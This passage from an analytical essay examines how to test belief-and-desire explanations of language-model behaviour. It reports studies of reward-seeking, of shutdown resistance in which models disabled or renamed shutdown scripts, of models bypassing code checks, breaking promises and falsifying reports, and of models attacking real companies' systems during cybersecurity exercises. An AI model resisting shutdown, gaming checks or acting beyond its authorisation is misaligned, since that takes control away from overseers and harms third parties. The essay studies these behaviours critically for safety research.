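If the explanation "it believed B and wanted D, so it did A" is accurate, A should become rarer when we remove either the belief or the desire and leave the other in place. The woman who walks to the fridge for a beer should stay in her chair if we convince her that the beer is gone, even though she still wants one. She should also stay there if we hand her a beer, even though she still thinks there is more in the fridge. If she got up only because the fridge door was open, neither change would stop her.

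We learn more by testing all four combinations of belief and desire than by removing only one at a time. Suppose a model does A 60% of the time when it has both the belief and the desire, and 5% of the time when it lacks either or both. The belief then adds 55 percentage points if the desire is present and nothing if it is absent, as the explanation predicts. Now suppose the rate is 60% with both, 30% with only the desire, 35% with only the belief and 5% with neither. Removing either one still makes A rarer, but the belief adds 30 points whether or not the model has the desire. The belief must be affecting the output in a way that doesn't depend on the desire, perhaps by priming the model to do A.

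A negative result is harder to interpret when a second reason could produce the same behavior. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Alice may still go to her office when the e-mail is down, because she has another reason to go. To find out whether the e-mail mattered, we would have to remove the other reason as well.

### Predictions for the Sydney reply

The table shows whether the chatbot should agree less often that Sydney is the capital of Australia after each of four changes.

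| Change | Sincere error | People-pleasing | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes certain that the capital is Canberra, and its aims stay the same | Rarer | No rarer | No rarer |
| It stops caring whether its answers are right, and its beliefs stay the same | Rarer | No rarer | No rarer |
| It comes to believe that this user enjoys being corrected, and its aims stay the same | No rarer | Rarer | No rarer |
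| It stops wanting to please the user, and its beliefs stay the same | No rarer | Rarer | No rarer |

The last column assumes that the chatbot has a fixed habit of agreeing with people who insist. Without that assumption, the likely-text explanation makes no predictions, because it can fit any result. For example, if we write in the prompt that the user enjoys being corrected, a correction also becomes a more likely continuation. If we changed the belief through training instead, someone could still reply that the training changed which text was likely.

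People-pleasing failed a version of the third test when Shapira and colleagues hid the answer from the user.

### Outcomes that would happen anyway

Removing a desire is harder, because a chatbot may still want something after we tell it to stop. But we can sometimes satisfy the desire in advance, as when we hand the woman a beer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a criterion of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

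The criterion separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The money is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 20, and he doesn't care about the car, so he gains 80 by lighting the fire. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would gain 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he would not light the fire. He therefore intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 80 from the fire and nothing from leaving the garage alone, so he would still light it. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he foresaw that the fire would do so.

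When an agent has several reasons for a choice, guaranteeing one of the outcomes it wants may not change that choice. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each outcome is worth 40 to her and the donation costs 60, so she gains 60 by giving. If one outcome were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would gain only 40 by keeping her money, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, she would gain 80 by keeping it, so she would not give. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if they were all guaranteed, as long as no smaller part of the set would do so. Alice also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but that outcome is not intended because it belongs to no such set.

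They tried the criterion on GPT-4 by editing its prompts. When they gave it the goal of making the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it still hinted at a banana.

In another case, such an edit gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the criterion implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had this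 knowledge.

We could apply the criterion to the Sydney reply by convincing the chatbot that either answer will please the user equally. If it had agreed in order to please the user, it would no longer have a reason to agree, and it should go back to saying Canberra if it has even a slight preference for correct answers.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a belief-and-intention explanation on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might therefore do something because it wants the grader's approval and believes the action will earn it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader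 rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that wants to do what they intend. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the model believe that the grader and the developers want different things.

They used questions about programming style that have no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a step-by-step loop. They trained two copies of a model by synthetic document finetuning. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards comprehensions and a rival authority that prefers loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The rival was either chatbot users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union law. Each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the rival, including invented style guides and a staff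 meeting transcript.

They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, rival prefers the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers *f*),

where *R* is the share of outputs that have feature *f*, such as using comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour.

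Because both preferences change at once, the gap measures the grader's influence minus the rival's. If each authority's preference shifts the rate by 20 points in its own direction, the two effects cancel and the gap is zero, even though the model responds to both. A gap of zero therefore does not show that the grader's preference has no effect on the model.

Højmark and colleagues averaged differences in log-odds across features, rather than differences in percentage points, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. A four-point rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, while a four-point rise from 48% to 52% multiplies them by only about 1.2.

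### The gap grows during training

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever rival they used. The rise was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on some other sets, including one of longer exercises.

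They also compared the rivals with each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, and found comparatively little change. They conclude that the model became more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each comparison measures the difference between two authorities' influence. If every authority's influence doubled, any lead the grader already had would double too, but two equally influential rivals would still show no difference. Even then, the model's behaviour would depend more than before on its beliefs about the grader.

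Another test concerned honesty. The model needed a tool to finish a programming task, but could get it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The copies also differed more at the late checkpoint in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

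We can also use these rates to estimate the minimum share of broken promises that depended on the model's beliefs. In 100 runs, the late checkpoint's first copy would break about 87 promises, and reversing its beliefs would reduce that to about 9. So at most 9 of the 87 would have been broken anyway, and at least 78 (90%) depended on the difference in beliefs. At the early checkpoint, we can be sure of this for only 16 of 40 (40%). If the copies differed only in these beliefs, "It broke its promise because it believed the grader rewards finishing the task" is a much safer explanation of a broken promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

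### Other things the documents could change

Højmark and colleagues used two copies and a rival authority because simpler experiments had problems. They first gave models documents about only one authority. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer, because a new belief about one authority produced a new belief about another. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Giving the rival the opposite preference blocks that inference.

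*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the training might just make comprehensions more salient. A model that has read thousands of documents about comprehensions may use them more often, regardless of who likes them. In the promise test, for example, both copies at the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so often. Someone who had compared only the first copy with the original model would have concluded that learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made the model more honest. Comparing the two copies with each other largely avoids this problem, because both had read about honesty.

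Stating the preferences in the prompt would have required far fewer resources, but models can distrust claims made there. In one case when Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between users and grader as a test and followed the users' preference. With the preferences stated in the prompt, the measured gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints.

Training on documents puts no such claim in the prompt, but a model might still notice that a belief had been planted. The researchers used other models to search about 80,000 outputs for signs of such doubt, and checked the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one that raised the possibility that the information about grading was "a red herring". The search could not detect doubts that did not appear in the outputs.

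A model could also imitate behaviour it has read about. The AI company Anthropic has trained models on one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often games its reward, and on another about a Claude that never does, to see how this affects the models' behaviour. If a model trained on the first set starts gaming its reward, it may be copying the fictional Claude. To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues described only what the authorities reward.

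Alternatively, the late checkpoint may have acted on the documents more because it remembered them more often. It did mention them more in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still appeared to grow, but very few of the early checkpoint's outputs met this condition.

### The same documents in models with different aims

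To test whether the desire matters too, Højmark and colleagues gave the same documents to models with different aims. They first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users.

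The method worked less well on the version that aimed to please users. On three of the four sets of tasks, that version slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that this version had learned its aim least well. Training did move its gaps towards users, so the method detected the change even where it failed to identify the aim.

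They also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to solve programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code, a form of reward hacking. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Each original model and its reward-hacking version were given the same documents, so the same change of belief had a larger effect in the models that had learned to cheat for reward. We would expect this if the belief affects behaviour through a desire for reward.

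However, changing what a model wants can also change what it seems to believe. After one round of document training, the version that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership correctly reported European law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers left out the documents about the leadership, it was right every time. With those documents included, it recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers but gave the leadership's because it was thinking about what the leadership would want. An experimenter who relied on direct questions could therefore conclude that a model lacks a belief when a strong desire is actually changing its answers.

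### A new belief, a role or a reason to mislead

Smith and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. For example, we can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. But we may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model answers differently after we change its situation, it may have a new belief, it may be playing a role, or it may believe what it did before but now have a reason to mislead us.

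In one of their examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think that Gemma more probably wanted to refuse than to deceive the user, and that it gave a wrong letter as a compromise because the user had demanded one. A wrong letter from a model that knows the answer may look like deception meant to prevent harm, but nobody who wanted the deception to succeed would immediately reveal it.

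Training a model on documents doesn't remove this difficulty. Some researchers argue that an implanted belief has to be tested like any other, and Slocum and colleagues found that the training sometimes fails to implant the belief. The models that read about graders and programming style may have learned to write as though they lived in that fictional world. No prompt told them to play a role, which makes this less likely, but a programming task might be enough to trigger it. An experimenter could check by making clear that no fiction is involved and by asking the models for advice outside such tasks, such as which style a student should use to pass an automatic grader.

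Changing the model's beliefs about incentives is a particular worry in the promise test. If a model reads that its grader rewards honesty, it may come to value honesty more for its own sake. The documents would then have changed both its belief and its desire, so the test could not show which one made the model keep its promise.

### What a result would show on each reading

The result supports the explanation if changing the belief changes the behaviour, and does so mainly in models that have the desire. How strongly it supports the explanation depends on what a belief is.

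| Reading | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The attributions predict behaviour in new circumstances, which is a reason to think they are true | Other attributions may predict better, though one failure need not overturn a good overall interpretation |
| Dispositional reading | The model has one of the tendencies that go with the belief and desire | The model lacks that tendency, which counts against the attributions unless something excuses it |
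| Inner-state reading | Something that the training changed inside the network affects the output, and it could be the belief | Either the network has no such belief, or it has one that did not affect this output |
| Purely mechanistic reading | The training changed the weights, and this changed the output | The explanation fails even as a guide to what affects the output |

A positive result is therefore strongest as evidence of belief under interpretationism, which requires only successful predictions across enough circumstances. On a dispositional view, we would also want to know whether the model has the other tendencies that go with the belief, such as stating it when asked. The Leadership-pleasing model often failed to state what European law favors, so on this view it was at best an in-between believer, unless its wish to please excuses the failure.

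On the inner-state reading, the experimenter still has to identify the state that is the belief. Training on thousands of documents changes many weights, so the two copies may differ in ways unrelated to a belief about the grader. The experimenter could look for a state that differs between the copies and transfer it from the first copy to the second. If the second copy then wrote comprehensions and also gave different advice about how to please a grader, that state would be a good candidate for the belief.

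Someone who accepts the purely mechanistic reading can agree with all the measurements, but would still have to explain why documents about a grader's preferences change how a model writes code, and why the effect is larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. The belief-and-intention explanation predicted both results without any knowledge of the weights. A mechanist can call it a useful shortcut, but would need to find the mechanism to show that it is only a shortcut.

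## Telling apart rival motives for the same action

A guest who leaves a party early may be bored, or she may be worried about missing the last train. We can't tell which from her leaving, because either motive could explain it. To find out, we need a situation where the two motives would lead her to act differently. If a friend offers to drive her home at midnight, she will probably stay if she was worried about the train, but not if she was bored.

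When behaviour fits several motives equally well, it can't show which one produced it. This is a particular problem with capable language models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, points out that a model might behave well because it shares our values or because it knows that someone is testing it. We should therefore judge an explanation against specific rivals, and count a correct prediction in its favour only if a serious rival predicted something else.

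The real motive may also be one that nobody has thought of. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received fake, defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, and then invented web search results, which looked like deception. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an AI system, and that it had learned in training to ignore such text.

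### Models that resist shutdown

In shutdown resistance, a model interferes with an attempt to turn it off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's experiments on this, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, for example by disabling the shutdown script.

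Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

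Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to.

### Survival or an unfinished task

These models may want to survive, but other motives could explain the same behavior. A model might want to finish its task and believe that shutdown would prevent this. Or it might want to do what the user asks and be unsure whether the user would rather it finished the task or shut down. The table shows how each explanation predicts the model will react to three changes in the test.

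| Change | It wants to survive | It wants to finish the task | It is unsure what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | Complies |
| Shutdown also means that a newer model will replace it | Resists more | Resists about as much | Resists about as much |
| The prompt says that shutdown comes first | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Complies |

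In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried all three changes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using their own version of the maths task. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade, counting a run only if the model's next action was to run the command that would shut it down. At first, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it usually tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the files involved. When the team added to the prompt that a shutdown message might appear and that Gemini must comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the other 16%, its actions included renaming the script and removing the permission to run it. Whenever it failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress.

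The team then told Gemini explicitly that allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same two prompts eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. These tests could still have missed rare resistance. If Gemini resisted 0.3% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs.

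Finally, the team restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is the best evidence against a wish to survive, because the prompt contained no instruction that shutdown took precedence, and a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the maths as before. The result suggests that the models resisted shutdown during the task only so that they could finish it.

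The other results are harder to interpret. The prompt that gave shutdown precedence also told Gemini to keep running the command, because the team had noticed that it sometimes ran no command, thinking that this was how to accept shutdown. Their strict measure counted running no command as a failure to comply. Some of the apparent resistance may have been a mistaken attempt to obey, so the rise to 100% may not be entirely due to giving shutdown precedence.

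Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. Without the advance warning, 33% of the non-compliant runs included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but 89% of them included this speculation. If Gemini didn't believe it would be replaced, telling it that it would be was a poor test of whether it wanted to survive.

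### When a motive gives way to an instruction

The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the task, where they reduced resistance less than the team's own wording did, so small differences in wording matter. But the team tested only Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, and most of the resistance that remained in Palisade's experiments came from Grok 4. Uncertainty about the user's wishes is a weak explanation of Grok 4's 67% resistance rate, because the prompt already included instructions for what to do if shutdown interfered with the task. A strong drive to finish the task explains it better, although Grok 4 may also have treated the shutdown message as a puzzle.

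Palisade's researchers agree that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed the models wanted to survive. They say current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. The two groups now disagree only about what it means that the models yielded to a clear instruction.

Thorstad, a critic of the DeepMind team's conclusion, replied that the models may have had a reason to avoid shutdown all along but cared more about following explicit instructions. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it drops it when told to, even though it still wants it. Similarly, suppose that finishing the task is worth 3 to a model, obeying a vague instruction is worth 2 and obeying a clear one is worth 5. The model will resist shutdown when the instruction is vague and comply when it is clear, but its desire to finish is the same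 in both cases.

This reply is correct, and it limits what the precedence test can show. If a model yields to a clear instruction, any motive it has for resisting must be weaker than its motive for obeying. Knowing this helps predict whether the model will shut down when told to, but it doesn't explain why the model resisted when the instruction was vague.

The DeepMind team claim that this test provides little evidence for a wish to survive, since the models' behaviour depended so heavily on the wording, but they do not claim to have ruled one out. They care where a goal comes from partly because developers can add instructions, such as always to allow shutdown, to limit a goal that a model takes from its prompt. Such instructions may not work on a goal that the model brings to every conversation. The critic thinks this difference matters less, because a model can't finish most tasks once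 it is turned off. It could therefore rediscover the value of avoiding shutdown in each new conversation, and developers can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

### Investigating a model's motives

Model forensics is the study of why a model did something harmful or suspicious. *Model Incrimination* proposes a two-step method and applies it to six test environments. Researchers first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motive, then test them by changing the situation. Omissions in the chain of thought matter less when researchers use it only as a source of hypotheses. Since nobody can look up the true motive, several independent experiments should support a conclusion before researchers accept it.

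The main aim is to distinguish misalignment from mistakes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. The distinction depends on what the system believed, so researchers need the same sort of evidence as they do for any other attribution of belief. It also leaves out cases in between. If Gemini was unsure whether the user wanted it to finish the maths or shut down, it did not know that it was violating the user's intent, but it had some idea that it might be, which we would call reckless in a person.

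The post's standard is that a motive should be a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts. By that standard, "it wanted to finish the maths problems" is a poor explanation of shutdown resistance, because it applies to only one experiment. "It goes to great lengths to complete its tasks" is better, because it also fits Palisade's finding that o1 and o3 tried to win at chess by hacking the game.

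A model may also have several motives at once. In one forensic investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and discovered that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. It disclosed its concerns in the email 65% of the time. Removing the ethically troubling details reduced this to 35%, and also removing several other possible reasons, such as legal risk and harm to investors, reduced it to about 3%. When the researchers changed the email's recipient, Kimi raised its concerns with the company's board 88% of the time, but with a regulator only 23% of the time and a reporter 29%. If its only motive had been to stop the surveillance, we would expect it to tell regulators and reporters more often.

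### A lazy model

In another investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up an automatic check on a code library and then commit a small file (save it to the project's history). The check looks for type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number, and blocks the commit if it finds any. The library already contained many of these errors. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

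The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding the work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If it wrongly thought it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked what somebody else should do in the same situation, but it never did.

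The first result alone would also fit a model that doubted it could fix so many errors, since a smaller job is more likely to succeed. An experimenter could separate laziness from doubt by giving the model many errors that are tedious but trivial to correct. A lazy model would still have a reason to take the shortcut, but one that only doubted its ability would not.

The researchers then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that if it did, it would try to hide what it had done. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, where a narrow review would miss the shortcut and a broad one would reveal it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors. They concluded that Kimi had been lazy but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

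How reassuring this is depends on how often a model that knew would have tried to hide the shortcut. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that Kimi knew and that it didn't, and that a model that didn't know would never show signs of a cover-up. If a model that knew would show such signs nine times out of ten, finding none lowers the probability that Kimi knew to

0.1/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

If a model that knew would show them only two times out of ten, the probability is still

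0.8/(0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%.

The researchers note that a model that knew the user would object might still not hide anything, because it might suspect a test, not understand how the review worked, or be unwilling to cover up. They could estimate their test's sensitivity by running it on a model they had told in advance that the user would object.

Knowing that someone will disapprove of an action is different from wanting to hide it. A person who parks in a no-parking zone in full view of a traffic warden may know that it isn't allowed. The definition of misalignment requires only this knowledge, so a model could meet it without trying to hide anything. Kimi sometimes reasoned that its approach was "more proper than the user's", which suggests that it knew it was departing from the instructions, though it may have thought the user would be pleased with the result.

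### Lessons from talking apes

In the 1970s, many researchers believed that apes were learning human language. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, has repeated some of those researchers' errors. For example, when the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The researchers recorded such impressive cases without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that the chimpanzee Nim could use language, later reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting his signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted almost entirely of repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation than language use was that he kept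 signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming. The first is that it relies on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that screens out bots. People who repeat this story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

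They also say that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although a model might have just played badly.

Their third criticism is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They compare two models. One is told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down. The other is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Either model may waver, but nobody would consider the second one dangerous. This is a good argument against inferring a wish to survive, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry, because a model that disables its off switch can do harm whatever its motive.

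Their final criticism is that researchers use mentalistic language that their results don't justify. To show that a model deceived someone, for instance, researchers would have to show that it kept an accurate view of the facts while saying something false. This demand is fair, but a simpler explanation can be mentalistic too. If we say that Nim signed until he got an orange, we still imply that he wanted one. Similarly, the DeepMind team explained Gemini's shutdown resistance by saying that it wanted to do what the user asked and was unsure what that was. The team's controls replaced one belief-and-intention explanation with another that had better support.

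### Which later studies meet the criticism

Palisade's experiments are now much more than anecdotes, because Schlatter and colleagues report rates for thirteen models and show how these rates change with the prompt. The DeepMind team's test also includes the required hypotheses and controls, but it covers only three models and one kind of task.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence of what a model does, what harm this causes and why the model does it. They think claims about intent need evidence of why the model acts, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations. They also think shutdown research may not yet distinguish self-preservation from unclear instructions or a drive to complete tasks. This is slightly too pessimistic. Sending the shutdown message after the task distinguishes self-preservation from the other two explanations, at least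 if the models took the message seriously, although it does not distinguish those two from each other.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) address the lack of controls on a larger scale in *SchemeArena*. They built 400 scenarios in which they could separately vary the model's long-term goal, the pressure on it, any hints about how to scheme, and how closely someone was watching. Giving the model a long-term goal increased scheming the most. However, they kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given both a goal and a hint. The results therefore don't show how common scheming is, and they may exaggerate the effect of the goal, because this selection favours scenarios in which a goal leads to scheming. The goal also came from the prompt, so the models may partly have been following instructions, as in the dessert example.

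Two other studies look more closely at what the model believed. *AM-Bench* (2026) checks whether a model's reasoning shows that it noticed the threat to it and the opportunity to misbehave, and whether it recognised that doing so would be wrong. This is sensible, because a model that never noticed a threat cannot have acted to avoid it. But a model may notice a threat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

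*Propensity Inference* (2026) reports an experiment that varied whether a forbidden action would achieve anything. If a model misbehaves to bring about some result, it should misbehave less when it believes that doing so won't work. The experimenters found only small effects, which is some evidence that the models were not strongly motivated by the consequences of their actions. They caution that they don't know whether the models held the intended beliefs about what would work, and that the relevant details were often easy to miss.

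Researchers still describe model behavior in terms of motives. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from two University of California campuses, in which seven models were given a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. According to the researchers, all seven "went to extraordinary lengths to preserve it" and did so "to preserve their peers". The second phrase states a motive. To support it, an experimenter would have to show that models protect another AI more than, say, an equally useful database that their task required them to delete.

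## A belief explanation that its authors revised

In July 2026, Anthropic attributed three serious incidents to what its models had believed. Six weeks later, after testing this explanation, the company said it had been too confident. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models had to find a secret hidden in a fictional organisation's network. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach the internet, and they acted against the real systems of outside organisations.

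The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, appeared on 30 July 2026. It attributed to the models a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. On this account, the models acted against real systems because they wanted to complete the exercise and believed the systems were simulated. The company therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The belief matters to that judgement, just as an actor who fires a loaded gun on stage is much less to blame if he sincerely believed it was a prop than if he suspected it was loaded.

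Anthropic revised the explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied solely on what Claude said it believed. It had treated this stated belief as the one that drove Claude's actions. It now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which it has not studied in the same depth as the others.

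Anthropic was investigating its own models, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The company has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, three METR researchers assessed a different document, working only from that document, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

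### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

The July explanation doesn't distinguish the belief that the systems were simulated from the belief that they were part of the exercise. Real systems could also be part of the exercise if the company that owned them agreed to let the organisers use them.

Claude Opus 4.7, which found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, usually answered that it had authorisation, even though it did not believe that the company was simulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its target. It answered 89% of the time that this was a real, operating company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The July account had already acknowledged that this model recognised the system as real. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that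 had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to it.

Anthropic then edited the transcript and resampled. Without edits, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice on the company's own system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and adding a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model's actions seem to have depended on what it believed about permission.

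The evidence for this is good but not perfect, because a prohibition both indicates that the model lacks permission and gives it an order. A model with no view about permission might still follow the order. A cleaner test would mention that the organisers had never contacted the company, without forbidding anything.

Even if Opus 4.7 acted on a sincere belief, that belief is a poor excuse. The model put the chance that it was dealing with an unrelated company at one in four, yet it raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

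### A model that stopped when its reasoning said "real"

The second model was an internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Partway through the exercise, its assigned target shut down. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped acting against it. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign.

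The stop turned out to be largely luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It might still have stopped eventually. If every further block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of at least one stop within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43%,

and within 500 actions about 94%. But if a run that fails to stop once is also likely to fail the next time, the model could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

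The next experiment is the best support for the July explanation, because it shows that the statements about reality in this model's reasoning controlled what the model did. Anthropic wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped in every run when Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, and in none when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening it stopped in 14% of runs, so interrupting the reasoning may have some effect, but one far too small to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

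The model went wrong earlier, in how it got from the evidence to the belief. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its long deliberation, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet, whereas the model had labelled only 31% that way in its original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the whole deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation.

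Anthropic also added instructions that allowed the model to end the exercise without penalty if a technical failure had made the task impossible. With these instructions, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone in every run. Its drive to finish was therefore weaker than its behaviour had suggested, and it may have carried on partly because it had no approved way to stop.

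### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

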